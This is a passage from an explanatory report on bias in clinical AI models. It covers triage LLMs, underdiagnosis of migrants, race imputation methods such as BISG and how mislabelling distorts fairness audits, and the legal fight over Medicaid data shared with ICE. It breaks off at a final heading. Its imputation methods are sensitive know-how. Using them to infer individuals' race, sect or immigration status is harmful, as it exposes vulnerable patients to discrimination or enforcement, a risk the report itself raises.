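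All nine models showed these patterns, though the details may depend on the model and the country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected their output more often than education did. Qwen, for example, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

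*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to triage, in which staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Ten open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, rated 352 real cases from a children's emergency department on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one line to each case, for example that the family had no insurance or needed an interpreter. They instructed the models to ignore such details.

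The models often failed to keep their ratings consistent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its rating in 16% of comparisons, mostly by one level. Further training on triage cases reduced this to 5%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably more stable, so a hospital cannot assume that a medical model will be safer.

The 16% probably overstates the bias, because the researchers compared each altered case with an original that had no extra line. Some ratings may have changed just because the text was longer. Comparing "requires an interpreter" with "speaks English" would be a better test. The overall figure also combines interpreter need with details such as arrival by ambulance, which could reasonably affect a judgement of urgency.

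Many of these experiments use invented patients. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used simulated clinic cases, and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 synthetic ones. A label such as "homeless" stands out in a short case. A real record might mention a shelter once in forty pages, and the effect there could be weaker or harder to notice.

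### Patients with limited command of the language

A language barrier can affect a model at several points, and most studies examine only one. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) tested how well language models diagnose patients when prompted in different languages. OpenAI's o3 was the only model whose overall performance did not depend on the language. DeepSeek-R1, which like o3 reasons at length before answering, had one of the smaller gaps between languages. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may well be smaller in current models.

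A patient who writes in a second language may also make mistakes or sound hesitant. MIT News reported in 2025 on a study that altered patients' messages by adding typos, extra spaces, or informal and uncertain wording. The changes made language models more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home, including some who needed to see a doctor. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* puts the increase at 7–9%. The changes affected the advice given to women more. A Tigrinya speaker writing in English would make different mistakes from those the researchers added, but the result suggests that patients who struggle to write in the local language could be wrongly told to stay at home.

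Speech recognition and machine translation can also introduce errors. If a patient with an accent says "fifteen" and the program transcribes it as "fifty", any model that uses the note will work from the wrong number. An audit that starts from the finished note would not detect the mistake.

AI can also make care easier to reach for people who don't speak the main language. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports on automated calls that offered patients a home test for bowel cancer in English or Spanish. The test was accepted by 18.2% of Spanish speakers and 7.1% of English speakers, and the gap was similar after adjusting for differences between the patients and calls. These figures come from the system's developer. They show that Spanish speakers were willing to accept a test offered in Spanish, but not that the system interpreted Spanish as accurately as English,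 or that a human caller would have done worse.

### Why the gaps arise

A shortage of training examples from some groups, the usual explanation for these differences, cannot fully account for them. Women make up nearly half of the patients in the X-ray collections, yet the networks still underdiagnosed them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst results.

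The mix of diseases in each group may also matter. The patients the networks missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A network will therefore miss more patients in a group where the conditions it often misses are more common, even if it detects each condition equally well in every group.

Lack of data is probably a bigger problem for migrants. *Large language models and antimicrobial resistance among migrants*, a 2026 perspective, argues that little electronic data captures how minority groups talk about their health. It suggests creating artificial patients by blending the data of similar real ones. This can even out the number of patients in each group, but it cannot add a symptom that none of the real patients had or a phrase that none of them used.

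Records can also be incomplete in ways that make people look healthier than they are. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks partly from earlier ones. A refugee who was treated for a heart attack in Aleppo may have no record of it in Berlin, so the model would calculate their risk as if it had never happened. A similar problem affects patients who see doctors less often, because they are diagnosed later. If a model correctly identifies diabetes in such a patient a year before any doctor tests for it, an evaluation based on the record would count the prediction as a false alarm.

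### Migrants and refugees

These are good reasons to expect that clinical models work worse for some migrants, but almost nobody has measured whether they do. No study has turned up that clearly compares a clinical model's error rates for refugees with those for other patients. The closest comparison by immigration status uses data from phones and fitness trackers rather than medical records.

In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) tested eight algorithms designed to detect depression from data on sleep, movement and phone use. The data came from about 500 students at one university between 2018 and 2021. The researchers compared accuracy, missed cases and false alarms by immigration status and four other traits, and found that every algorithm was biased on at least some of them.

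The published results don't show how large any gap for immigrants was. The results table marks which differences were statistically significant, but its numbers are the thresholds for significance, not the sizes of the gaps. Six of the eight algorithms also performed poorly overall, each with an average of sensitivity and specificity between 0.50 and 0.61, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. When Zhang and colleagues gave one of the better algorithms data on which students were the first in their family to attend college, the gap for those students disappeared, but new differences appeared for other traits, including gender.

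A model designed for undocumented immigrants provides even less evidence about differences between groups. Li, Wells and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Application of Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, used data on 300 people from a free hepatitis B screening programme in Texas to predict cholesterol-related health risk. They classed 199 people as undocumented for not giving a social security number, although a citizen might also leave that field blank. The model predicted the correct risk level, out of four, about 68% of the time. The paper gives that figure for everyone together, so it does not show whether the model worked better or worse for undocumented immigrants.

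Evidence is lacking partly because hospitals rarely know who belongs to these groups. Fischer and colleagues found that even a patient's birthplace is often missing, and the Toronto model that Garies and colleagues tested failed to identify nearly half of the migrants.

Even a hospital that knows which patients are refugees may have too few of them. Suppose a model detects a disease in 32 of 40 ill refugees, a sensitivity of 80%. For a measured sensitivity *s* and *n* ill patients, the approximate 95% margin of error is

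margin = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/40) ≈ 0.12.

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%, so the model might miss from almost one in three ill refugees to about one in twelve.

A small sample can easily hide a real gap. If a model's true sensitivity were 70% for refugees and 80% for everyone else, a study with 40 ill refugees and 1,000 other ill patients would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it would report no significant difference, which a hospital might mistake for evidence that the model is fair.

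To reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 246 refugees with the disease. If one refugee in ten had it, they would need to test about 2,460. The San Francisco study included only 343 refugees and asylees.

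## Fairness audits that rely on inferred group labels

A hospital can't measure how often a model misses disease in refugees without knowing which patients are refugees. But a list of those patients could do serious harm if it reached the wrong people.

A hospital can get group labels in three ways. It can ask patients, link its records to another dataset such as a resettlement agency's list, or impute the labels, which means guessing them from known correlations. Imputation needs no contact with patients, so organisations often resort to it. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* imputed race for 81% of the members of a large Massachusetts insurer, which had self-reported race for only the other 19%.

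### Imputing race from a surname and an address

The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. It combines a person's surname with where they live.

The first is the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of every surname that appears at least 100 times, and *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* reports that the 2010 list has about 160,000 names. The list gives *P*(*r* | *s*), the probability that someone with surname *s* belongs to race *r*.

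The second is the address. From census counts, the method takes *P*(*g* | *r*), the share of all the country's people of race *r* who live in area *g*. It multiplies the two numbers for each race and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*) / sum of the same product over all races.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Someone with that surname lives in a mostly Black area, which is home to 4 in every million White Americans, 75 in every million Black Americans and 2 in every million other Americans.

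| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the surname | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Residents of the area per million of that race | 4 | 75 | 2 |
| Product | 2.4 | 26.25 | 0.1 |
| BISG probability | 8% | 91% | less than 1% |

The surname alone suggested that this person was probably White, and the address reversed the guess.

Multiplying the numbers is correct only if surname and address are unrelated within each race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) say in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption is often implausible, partly because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. A newer version of the method adds first names, which requires a similar assumption.

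BISG still ranks people well. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, tested it on 1,921,133 members of a national health plan and found that its estimates correlated highly with self-reported race. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics (equivalent to AUCs) of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people. The method performs much worse for American Indians and people of several races, so *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* left out results for both groups.

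BISG has no category for migrants. A surname may suggest that a patient's family came from Vietnam, but not whether the patient was born there or arrived as a refugee. But *ℓBISG* (2026) extends the method to other traits by replacing the census table with lists of names typical of each group, and its tests include predicting religious sect in Lebanon. This would help auditors in countries without such a table, as well as anyone who wanted to identify members of a sect.

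### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a model misses disease in 40% of ill migrants and 20% of other ill patients, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor doesn't know which patients are migrants and relies on a classifier to flag them. The flagged group contains some non-migrants, who lower its miss rate, and the unflagged group contains some migrants, who raise its miss rate. The measured gap is therefore smaller than 20 points.

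The size of the effect depends on the PPV and on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who are truly outside the group. Let *m*₁ be the model's miss rate for migrants and *m*₀ its miss rate for everyone else. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the clinical model's errors, then

miss rate among flagged patients = PPV × *m*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *m*₀

miss rate among unflagged patients = (1 − NPV) × *m*₁ + NPV × *m*₀

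and subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1).

The better of the two Toronto classifiers that Garies and colleagues tested had a PPV of 72.6% and an NPV of 68.0%. The multiplier is 0.726 + 0.680 − 1 = 0.406, so the auditor would measure miss rates of 34.5% and 26.4%, a gap of about 8 points. A hospital that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points would wrongly pass the model. The auditor would also need six or seven times as many patients to detect this smaller gap as reliably as the true one.

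The problem gets worse when the group is small. If the Toronto classifier kept its sensitivity and specificity at clinics with fewer migrants, a true gap of 20 points would appear as follows.

| Share of ill patients who are migrants | PPV | NPV | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6% (Toronto test group) | 73% | 68% | 8.1 points |
| 20% | 44% | 88% | 6.4 points |
| 5% | 14% | 97% | 2.3 points |
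| 1% | 3% | 99% | 0.5 points |

For a rare group, the NPV is close to 100% with any classifier, so the observed gap depends almost entirely on the PPV. An auditor studying refugees should therefore prefer a label that misses many of them but is usually correct when it identifies someone as a refugee. If linkage to a resettlement list found half of a clinic's refugees and 95% of its matches were correct, the audit would measure a true 20-point gap as about 19 points, provided the refugees it found were typical.

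The formula must use the PPV and NPV for the ill patients being compared, which may differ from those for the whole clinic. Migrants may be more common among people with a given disease, and the disease can itself affect the label. For example, the diagnosis code for diabetes often ranked as an important feature in the Toronto classifier. In an audit of a model that predicts complications of diabetes, every patient would probably have that code. If the code raises the chance of a flag, the classifier would wrongly flag a larger share of Canadian-born patients in the audit than in the whole clinic.

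Poor group labels can hide differences in health. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of Scottish health records in which poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

### When some patients are easier to label than others

An auditor who knew the PPV and NPV could divide the observed gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap. This works only if labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, and in medical records they often won't be. For example, migrants are easy to flag if their notes mention an interpreter, but those notes may also describe their symptoms badly. Migrants who visit the clinic every month are also easy to flag, and their full records can help a model predict well.

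Suppose 400 of 1,000 ill patients are migrants. The classifier flags 200 of the migrants and 100 of the others. In all three cases below, the clinical model misses 40% of migrants and 20% of others, and only the distribution of misses among migrants changes.

| | Missed among flagged migrants | Missed among unflagged migrants | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels unrelated to misses | 40% | 40% | 8 points |
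| Flagged migrants have poorer records | 60% | 20% | 27 points |
| Flagged migrants have fuller records | 20% | 60% | −11 points |

The true gap is 20 points in every case, but in the last one the audit would make the model appear to work better for migrants. An auditor who has only the inferred labels can't tell which case applies.

Xin and colleagues found that inferred race labels both shrank and exaggerated disparities in one dataset. They took about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age group and sex. These premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. They then inferred everyone's race from first name, surname and address, giving each person the most likely label. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black, and the method correctly labelled 65% of all Black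 voters.

They first measured the effect of mislabelling alone by replacing each voter's premium with the average for that voter's true race. The gap shrank to $1.71. The formula above predicts about $1.68 if the comparison is treated as Black voters against everyone else. But with the actual premiums, the imputed labels gave a gap of $3.42, larger than the true one. Both the labels and the premiums depend partly on where people live, so the labelling errors were not random. After adjustment for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with imputed labels ($2.27) than with self-reported ones ($1.74).

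*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why the direction of the error varies. It compares two ways of using imputed probabilities of group membership. An auditor can give each person a single label if the probability exceeds a threshold, or count each person towards every group in proportion to the probabilities. With the second method, someone with a 70% chance of being White counts as 0.7 of a person in the White average and 0.3 in the other group's average.

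Chen and colleagues use examples of loans in a town with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. With single labels, everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as advantaged. Chen and colleagues calculated the true and single-label gaps in the first two rows below. The other figures come from applying the same methods.

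| Approval rates within each neighbourhood | True gap | Single labels | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups (all rich applicants approved, all poor ones rejected) | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 points higher for the disadvantaged group | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 10 points lower for the disadvantaged group | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The weighted method is exactly right when people with the same address have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Otherwise, its error in a group's average is

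error = −(average covariance, within each area, between belonging to the group and the outcome) / (group's share of the population).

If the model misses Black patients more often than their White neighbours, this covariance is positive for Black patients, so the method understates how often the model misses them.

On about 17 million real mortgage applications, single labels exaggerated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%. The true gap does not always lie between the two methods' estimates, since both are too high in the second row of the table.

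How an audit misjudges the racial gap in a clinical model's performance depends largely on why the model fails. Single labels will tend to exaggerate the gap if the model fails because some neighbourhoods have older X-ray machines. The weighted method will understate the gap if the model fails because an oximeter responds to skin colour, since neighbours of different races will then get different results.

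### Bounds when nobody knows who belongs to the group

An auditor can work out which gaps between groups are possible without assuming anything about the errors in the inferred labels. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) studies the usual situation, in which one dataset contains patients' outcomes and addresses, and another contains race and addresses. It proves that the two datasets are consistent with more than one gap unless the shared information perfectly predicts either race or the outcomes. More patients won't reveal which gap is correct, because neither dataset links each person's race to their outcome.

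The range comes from simple counting. If an area has *N* ill patients, of whom *B* are Black and the model misses *M*, then

max(0, *B* + *M* − *N*) ≤ missed Black patients ≤ min(*B*, *M*).

If a model misses 30 of 100 ill patients, and 40 of the 100 are Black, the number of Black patients missed could be anything from 0 to 30. The model might miss no Black patients and half of the others, or 75% of Black patients and none of the others.

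Segregation narrows the range of possible gaps. Suppose the model misses 30 patients in an area with 95 Black and 5 White patients, and 10 in an area with 5 Black and 95 White patients. In the first area, between 25 and 30 of the missed patients must be Black, and in the second, between 0 and 5. Overall, the model misses 25–35% of Black patients and 5–15% of White patients, so the gap is between 10 and 30 percentage points. The auditor can be sure that the model is worse for Black patients without knowing any patient's race. In practice the range would be wider, because a census gives the racial mix of an area's residents rather than of its ill patients.

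Kallus and colleagues tested their method on a model that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used data on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose correct doses doctors had already established, and hid race in the half they audited. They measured how often the model recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. When they used two genes that affect the dose and also vary with ancestry, the bounds showed that this rate was lower for Asian patients than for White patients. The direction of the gap between Black and White patients stayed unclear even when they added the patients' other medications. On mortgage data, where they used only county and income as proxies for race, every range of possible gaps included zero.

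Bounds show how uncertain an estimated disparity is, but auditors still face a dilemma. The bounds become useful when the proxies are good, and a proxy good enough to establish whether a disparity exists, such as a genetic test, may also come close to revealing each patient's race.

### Newer methods for incomplete data

Some newer methods replace the bounds with a single estimate by making a different assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduced one called BIRDiE, which uses surnames to separate the effect of race from that of place. Roughly, it compares people in the same area whose surnames suggest different races, and attributes any difference in their outcomes to race. Unlike the weighted method, it allows neighbours of different races to have different outcomes.

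BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, address and other recorded facts are known. This is doubtful for many clinical questions. Among Asian patients, for example, surnames distinguish people of Vietnamese origin from those of Indian origin, who may differ in language and disease risk. The assumption also fails if the clinical model uses patients' names as input. *ℓBISG* can supply the probabilities for BIRDiE, and on voter files from Florida and North Carolina it performed as well as standard BISG.

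Other researchers impute race from the medical record itself. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* compared four methods on the records of 5,309 children treated for staph infections in Atlanta, using individual and neighbourhood data. The best reached 84% accuracy for race and 91% for ethnicity, but the methods did worst on Hispanic children and those in the "Other" race category. Even with 91% overall accuracy, an audit can mislead if the errors fall mainly on the group it examines. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* explored using the patient's preferred language to fill gaps. This introduces a different error, because preferred language is little help in identifying the race or ethnicity of people who have switched to English.

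An audit may lack verified diagnoses as well as group labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a model that identifies depression in health records, where only 872 of about 29,600 patients had a verified diagnosis. The method uses the unverified records to improve the estimates for White and non-White patients. But it requires each patient's race, so it cannot make up for missing group labels.

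An audit that finds no gap may mean little. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, points out that the result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit tested the wrong features, or the group was too small. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own software for approving treatments, found only small differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status, but described its comparisons by race as less conclusive because too few records included race.

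Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, recommends publishing each result beside a baseline that shows how much it varies by chance. In tests on US census survey data, hiding group labels changed which fairness method an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with every label present changed the recommendation in 54%. These results don't show that labels are unimportant, because Tomar hid them only from the fairness methods and used the true labels to measure gaps between groups. An auditor whose data lacks labels couldn't measure the gaps this way.

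### Imputed race belongs in group statistics

The advice to keep imputed race out of patients' medical records comes from a subcommittee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health. Its recommendations, reprinted in the institute's *Future Directions for the National Healthcare Quality and Disparities Reports* (2010), support using imputation to study disparities when direct answers are not available. The subcommittee also recommended that data systems keep imputed race distinct from self-reported race and, if feasible, store the probability with it, but that the probability never be used in clinical decisions.

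An organisation that uses imputed race to make decisions about individuals can treat some of them wrongly, as happened in a US case about car loans. Bogen and colleagues describe how regulators found in 2013 that the lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The regulators did not know who those borrowers were, so they used BISG to decide who should receive cheques from the $80 million settlement, and some White borrowers received compensation for racial discrimination. In a clinic, the equivalent mistake might be offering a patient the wrong interpreter or adjusting a risk score for the wrong race.

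The rule is sensible, but it does not make group statistics correct. The North Carolina data show that an average can be badly biased even if nobody looks at an individual label. The rule also does not fully protect patients, because someone has to compute a probability for each of them before adding the probabilities up. For immigration status, the file of individual probabilities is the main danger. Bogen and colleagues suggest storing inferred data separately and committing to use it only against discrimination. Deleting the file after the audit would be even safer.

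### Asking patients directly

Most of these problems disappear if patients state their own group, and staff may overestimate how hard it is to ask. The Institute of Medicine's *Race, Ethnicity, and Language Data* (2009) describes interviews in which some doctors and practice managers thought that collecting race was illegal, but most expected no trouble if they could explain to patients why they were asking. Ten hospitals in a programme to improve heart care called data collection one of their greatest challenges, but got it working in a relatively short time.

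The race on file may also differ from what patients or their parents report. In a survey of 4,333 parents, Freed and colleagues found that even under their most generous matching rules, the recorded race was wrong for about one child in five at one health system and one in nine at the other two. A nearly complete race field may therefore be less accurate than it looks. Hospitals that have the data also don't always use them for audits. In a 2006 survey, fewer than one in five US hospitals that collected race and ethnicity used them to compare care or outcomes between groups.

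In Toronto, only 164 people, about 1% of those who responded, answered "don't know" or "prefer not to answer" when asked if they were born in Canada. That is encouraging, but the patients Garies and colleagues could study were younger than the clinic's overall patient population (average age 45 rather than 50) and more often women. Staff had not offered the questionnaire to everyone, and people who feared the question may have avoided the form. Direct answers can therefore be biased too, though an auditor can at least see who is missing and try again to reach them.

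An audit can ask only a sample of patients about their migrant status. At a clinic like Toronto's, a random sample of about 540 people with the disease would include roughly 246 migrants, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% among migrants to within 5 percentage points. Where the law lets the hospital collect the answers for this purpose, it could keep them out of the medical record. The same sample would show how accurate any inferred labels are among patients with the disease, and whether the model misses the disease more often in migrants who are hard to label than in other migrants.

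This approach needs too many patients to work well for refugees. If 2% of a clinic's patients were refugees, finding 246 refugees with the disease would mean asking roughly 12,300 patients who have it. Linking patient records to a list of refugees through a trusted agency is more practical, ideally with the agency returning only the totals for each group. No such list exists for undocumented patients, and asking them about their status is riskier. A hospital that cannot promise to keep their answers from immigration authorities may have to go without auditing its model for them.

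## Immigration status in health data and its use for enforcement

American hospitals can no longer make that promise to patients who enrol in Medicaid. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, began giving patients' data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. A group of states sued, and the court papers describe in unusual detail how health data can reach an immigration agency.

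The case concerns recorded data, mainly immigration status and addresses in insurance files. It does not involve the use of a clinical model to infer anyone's status.

### From an insurance application to ICE

When a patient applies for Medicaid, sometimes with help from hospital staff, the state records the patient's citizenship or immigration status. States cannot demand this information about relatives who live with the patient but are not applying, according to *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. The state then sends enrolment data to CMS, which keeps it in a national database, T-MSIS. The plaintiff states in *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* allege that a July 2025 agreement gave ICE direct access to this database, which holds records on more than 78 million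 people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The Minnesota Department of Human Services tells patients that the state does not share their information directly with ICE. This is true but not very reassuring, because the state must send some data to CMS to run Medicaid, and CMS decides what to pass on.

Undocumented patients generally don't qualify for full Medicaid, but they still appear in its files because hospitals enrol them in Emergency Medicaid. This pays for emergency and pregnancy care for people who would qualify for full Medicaid if not for their citizenship status. *Medicaid data may be shared with ICE, advocate says*, from the nurse leaders' association AONL, notes that these people include students and workers with valid visas. Treating Emergency Medicaid enrolment as proof that a patient is undocumented would therefore misidentify some patients.

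The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the first dataset came from California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia, and estimates that about 1.6 million Californians were affected. It is unclear how useful the addresses were. KFF describes T-MSIS as slow to update, and the version researchers receive is almost two years old. ICE may get newer data, but some patients will still have moved, and officers could arrive at someone else's home.

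### What the court allowed

Since at least 2013, ICE had followed a policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and the government had publicised the policy to patients, doctors and states. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped the sharing and use of data from the 20 states that had sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) faulted the agencies for abandoning a long-standing policy without considering how this would disrupt Medicaid or whether ICE could manage with less data. ICE seemed to want mainly the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully, but CMS appeared to have given it access to all its information on every Medicaid patient, including citizens. The order did not find that giving health data to ICE was unlawful in itself.

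The agencies then published their reasons. ICE formally withdrew the 2013 policy in October, and CMS set out the legal argument in the Federal Register in November. One federal law requires any agency to give immigration authorities, on request, information in its records about "the identity and location of aliens". Another bars federal, state and local bodies from restricting the exchange of immigration information with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. ICE also argued that undocumented patients' reliance on the old policy deserved "little to no weight", partly because the law typically requires these patients to give the department such information anyway.

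The states replied that a right to request data does not give CMS the authority to hand it over, and that several privacy laws restrict the use of Medicaid data for other purposes. They also argued that patients had enrolled relying on the government's assurances, and that frightened patients would leave the programme, which would harm them and cost hospitals and states money.

Chhabria mostly sided with the government on the law in his second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (December 2025). He held that Congress had clearly entitled immigration authorities to basic information and that the privacy laws did not prevent CMS from sharing it. For the plaintiff states, by then 22, CMS could share a patient's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, but only for people "not lawfully residing in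 the United States". If CMS could not separate their data from that of citizens or permanent residents, or from sensitive health records, it could not share the data at all.

The judge blocked the rest of the policy because he found it "totally unclear". At a hearing, the government had said that ICE could obtain data only about people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. It then wrote in a brief that the policy "does not preclude the possibility" of obtaining citizens' data. He also found it hard to imagine why ICE would need anyone's medical information.

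The permitted list includes what an officer needs to find a person at home, though it leaves out diagnoses. An undocumented woman with diabetes may worry much more about ICE learning her address than her diagnosis. Sharing her address also discloses where everyone in her household lives, including relatives who never applied for Medicaid and children who are citizens.

### Data sent beyond the limits

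On 7 January 2026, nine days after the ruling, CMS gave ICE a dataset covering millions of people, some of them in the country legally. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that a separate dataset of refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. By the end of January, Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Medicaid Data Sharing Crisis* (2026) had warned that the government might break the court's order and help ICE track people who were lawfully present.

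The states spent more than two months trying to find out what CMS had sent. Their correspondence with government lawyers appears in the State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), filed in March. The states had proposed telling patients that ICE would not use the data of anyone with permission to live or work in the country. The government would not confirm this, replying that having a visa or green card (permanent residence) "is not completely determinative" of whether someone is legally present, since even a permanent resident can lose that status after committing a crime. It later said that ICE based its requests on its own list of removal cases, and that CMS supplied data on people "shown in the T-MSIS database as non-citizens".

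That last phrase probably explains much of the excess, because "non-citizen" covers permanent residents, refugees and students as well as undocumented people, a far wider category than the court had allowed. It doesn't explain why the Minnesota dataset included US citizens. Some of them may have been refugees who became citizens after the state recorded their status.

The government told the states in March that none of this data had entered the databases ICE officers use. At a hearing on 30 April, it agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for the time being (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria warned that the government would lose access to the data if it could not handle it carefully. In late May, after officials admitted that the January transfers had gone beyond his order, he paused the sharing itself.

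Further admissions in July showed that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the January dataset again while trying to send data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the file and said it had not used it for law enforcement, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies from January. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version.

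The states then revealed in a court filing that ICE had passed the January data to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir operates an app called ELITE that shows ICE agents the addresses of non-citizens who may be subject to deportation. When the states asked how the government had ensured that contractors deleted the data, the government answered that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the file was no longer there. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. Removing a file from a chat does not delete copies people have already downloaded, so the states had reason to want better evidence.

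Meanwhile the government asked the judge to widen the order to cover potentially all immigrants without permanent status. On 3 September 2026 he ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about releasing data on people with Temporary Protected Status, which the United States grants to people from certain countries in crisis, and on people protected under DACA, a programme for those who arrived as children. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the injunction's scope. No agreement had been reported by early December 2026.

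These limits protect only patients in the states that sued. In a separate case, a federal judge in New York refused to block the US health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including Homeland Security. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the nonprofits challenging the plan had failed to show that recipients faced irreparable harm.

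Even with an agreement, obeying the order would require sorting millions of people by whether they are lawfully in the country today, and the Medicaid file shows only what a state recorded earlier. In March the government offered to use only the data of people with a final removal order. That filter would be much more reliable because it depends on a decision already made about each person.

### Whether patients avoid care

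Most of the evidence that data sharing keeps patients away comes from people who work with them. NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports that, according to staff at Venice Family Clinic in Los Angeles, patients increasingly ask whether it is safe to stay on Medicaid, and that one worried patient dropped her coverage but later came back. In the lawsuit, Medicaid officials from four states and representatives of healthcare providers described immigrants leaving the programme and using less emergency and preventive care. The *Amicus Brief* (2025) from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group that supported the states, argues that the policy will also reduce access for lawfully present immigrants and US-born citizens.

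These accounts are believable, and Chhabria accepted the officials' statements as evidence of likely harm. But they are poor evidence of how large the effect is. Much of the evidence comes from people trying to win a lawsuit. Clinic staff meet the patients who come in and ask, but cannot count those who stay at home. Enrolment could also fall for reasons other than data sharing. In August 2025 CMS began asking states to recheck the immigration status of some enrollees, which could have frightened people or removed them from the programme. A survey asking immigrants whether they had avoided care would reach some of the people clinics miss, but those most afraid of the government may be the least willing to answer.

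Researchers measuring a policy's effect need a comparison group that the policy did not threaten. Haro-Ramos and colleagues used US-born patients, and found that uninsured emergency visits rose more among "likely undocumented" patients than among the US-born after the 2018 announcement on public benefits. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in hospital billing, cannot explain that difference. The result suggests that an announcement alone can lead some immigrants to stay out of public insurance.

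How far this finding applies to data sharing is uncertain. The effect might be larger now, because data sharing could lead to arrest, while the 2018 announcement threatened applications for permanent residence. It might also be smaller, if fewer patients have heard of the policy. The study measured how people paid for visits they made, so any patients frightened into staying away altogether would be missing from its data. If most of them were uninsured, their absence would have lowered the uninsured share and hidden part of the effect.

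Comparing Medicaid use in the 22 states protected by the court case with use elsewhere would reveal the policy's effect only if patients in the protected states felt safer. They may not have, since those states told the court in March that they could not explain to residents whose data ICE was receiving. If patients everywhere were equally frightened, the comparison would show no difference and could wrongly suggest that the policy did no harm.

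Hospitals must decide whether to warn patients considering Emergency Medicaid that the government could share their immigration status and address with ICE. Sarah Grusin, an attorney at the National Health Law Program, says they should, and she advises families to weigh that risk against their need for care. Patients can't make an informed choice without the warning, but it may lead some to refuse coverage and receive a bill they can't pay, or to leave before seeing a doctor.

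### Whether to write status in the notes

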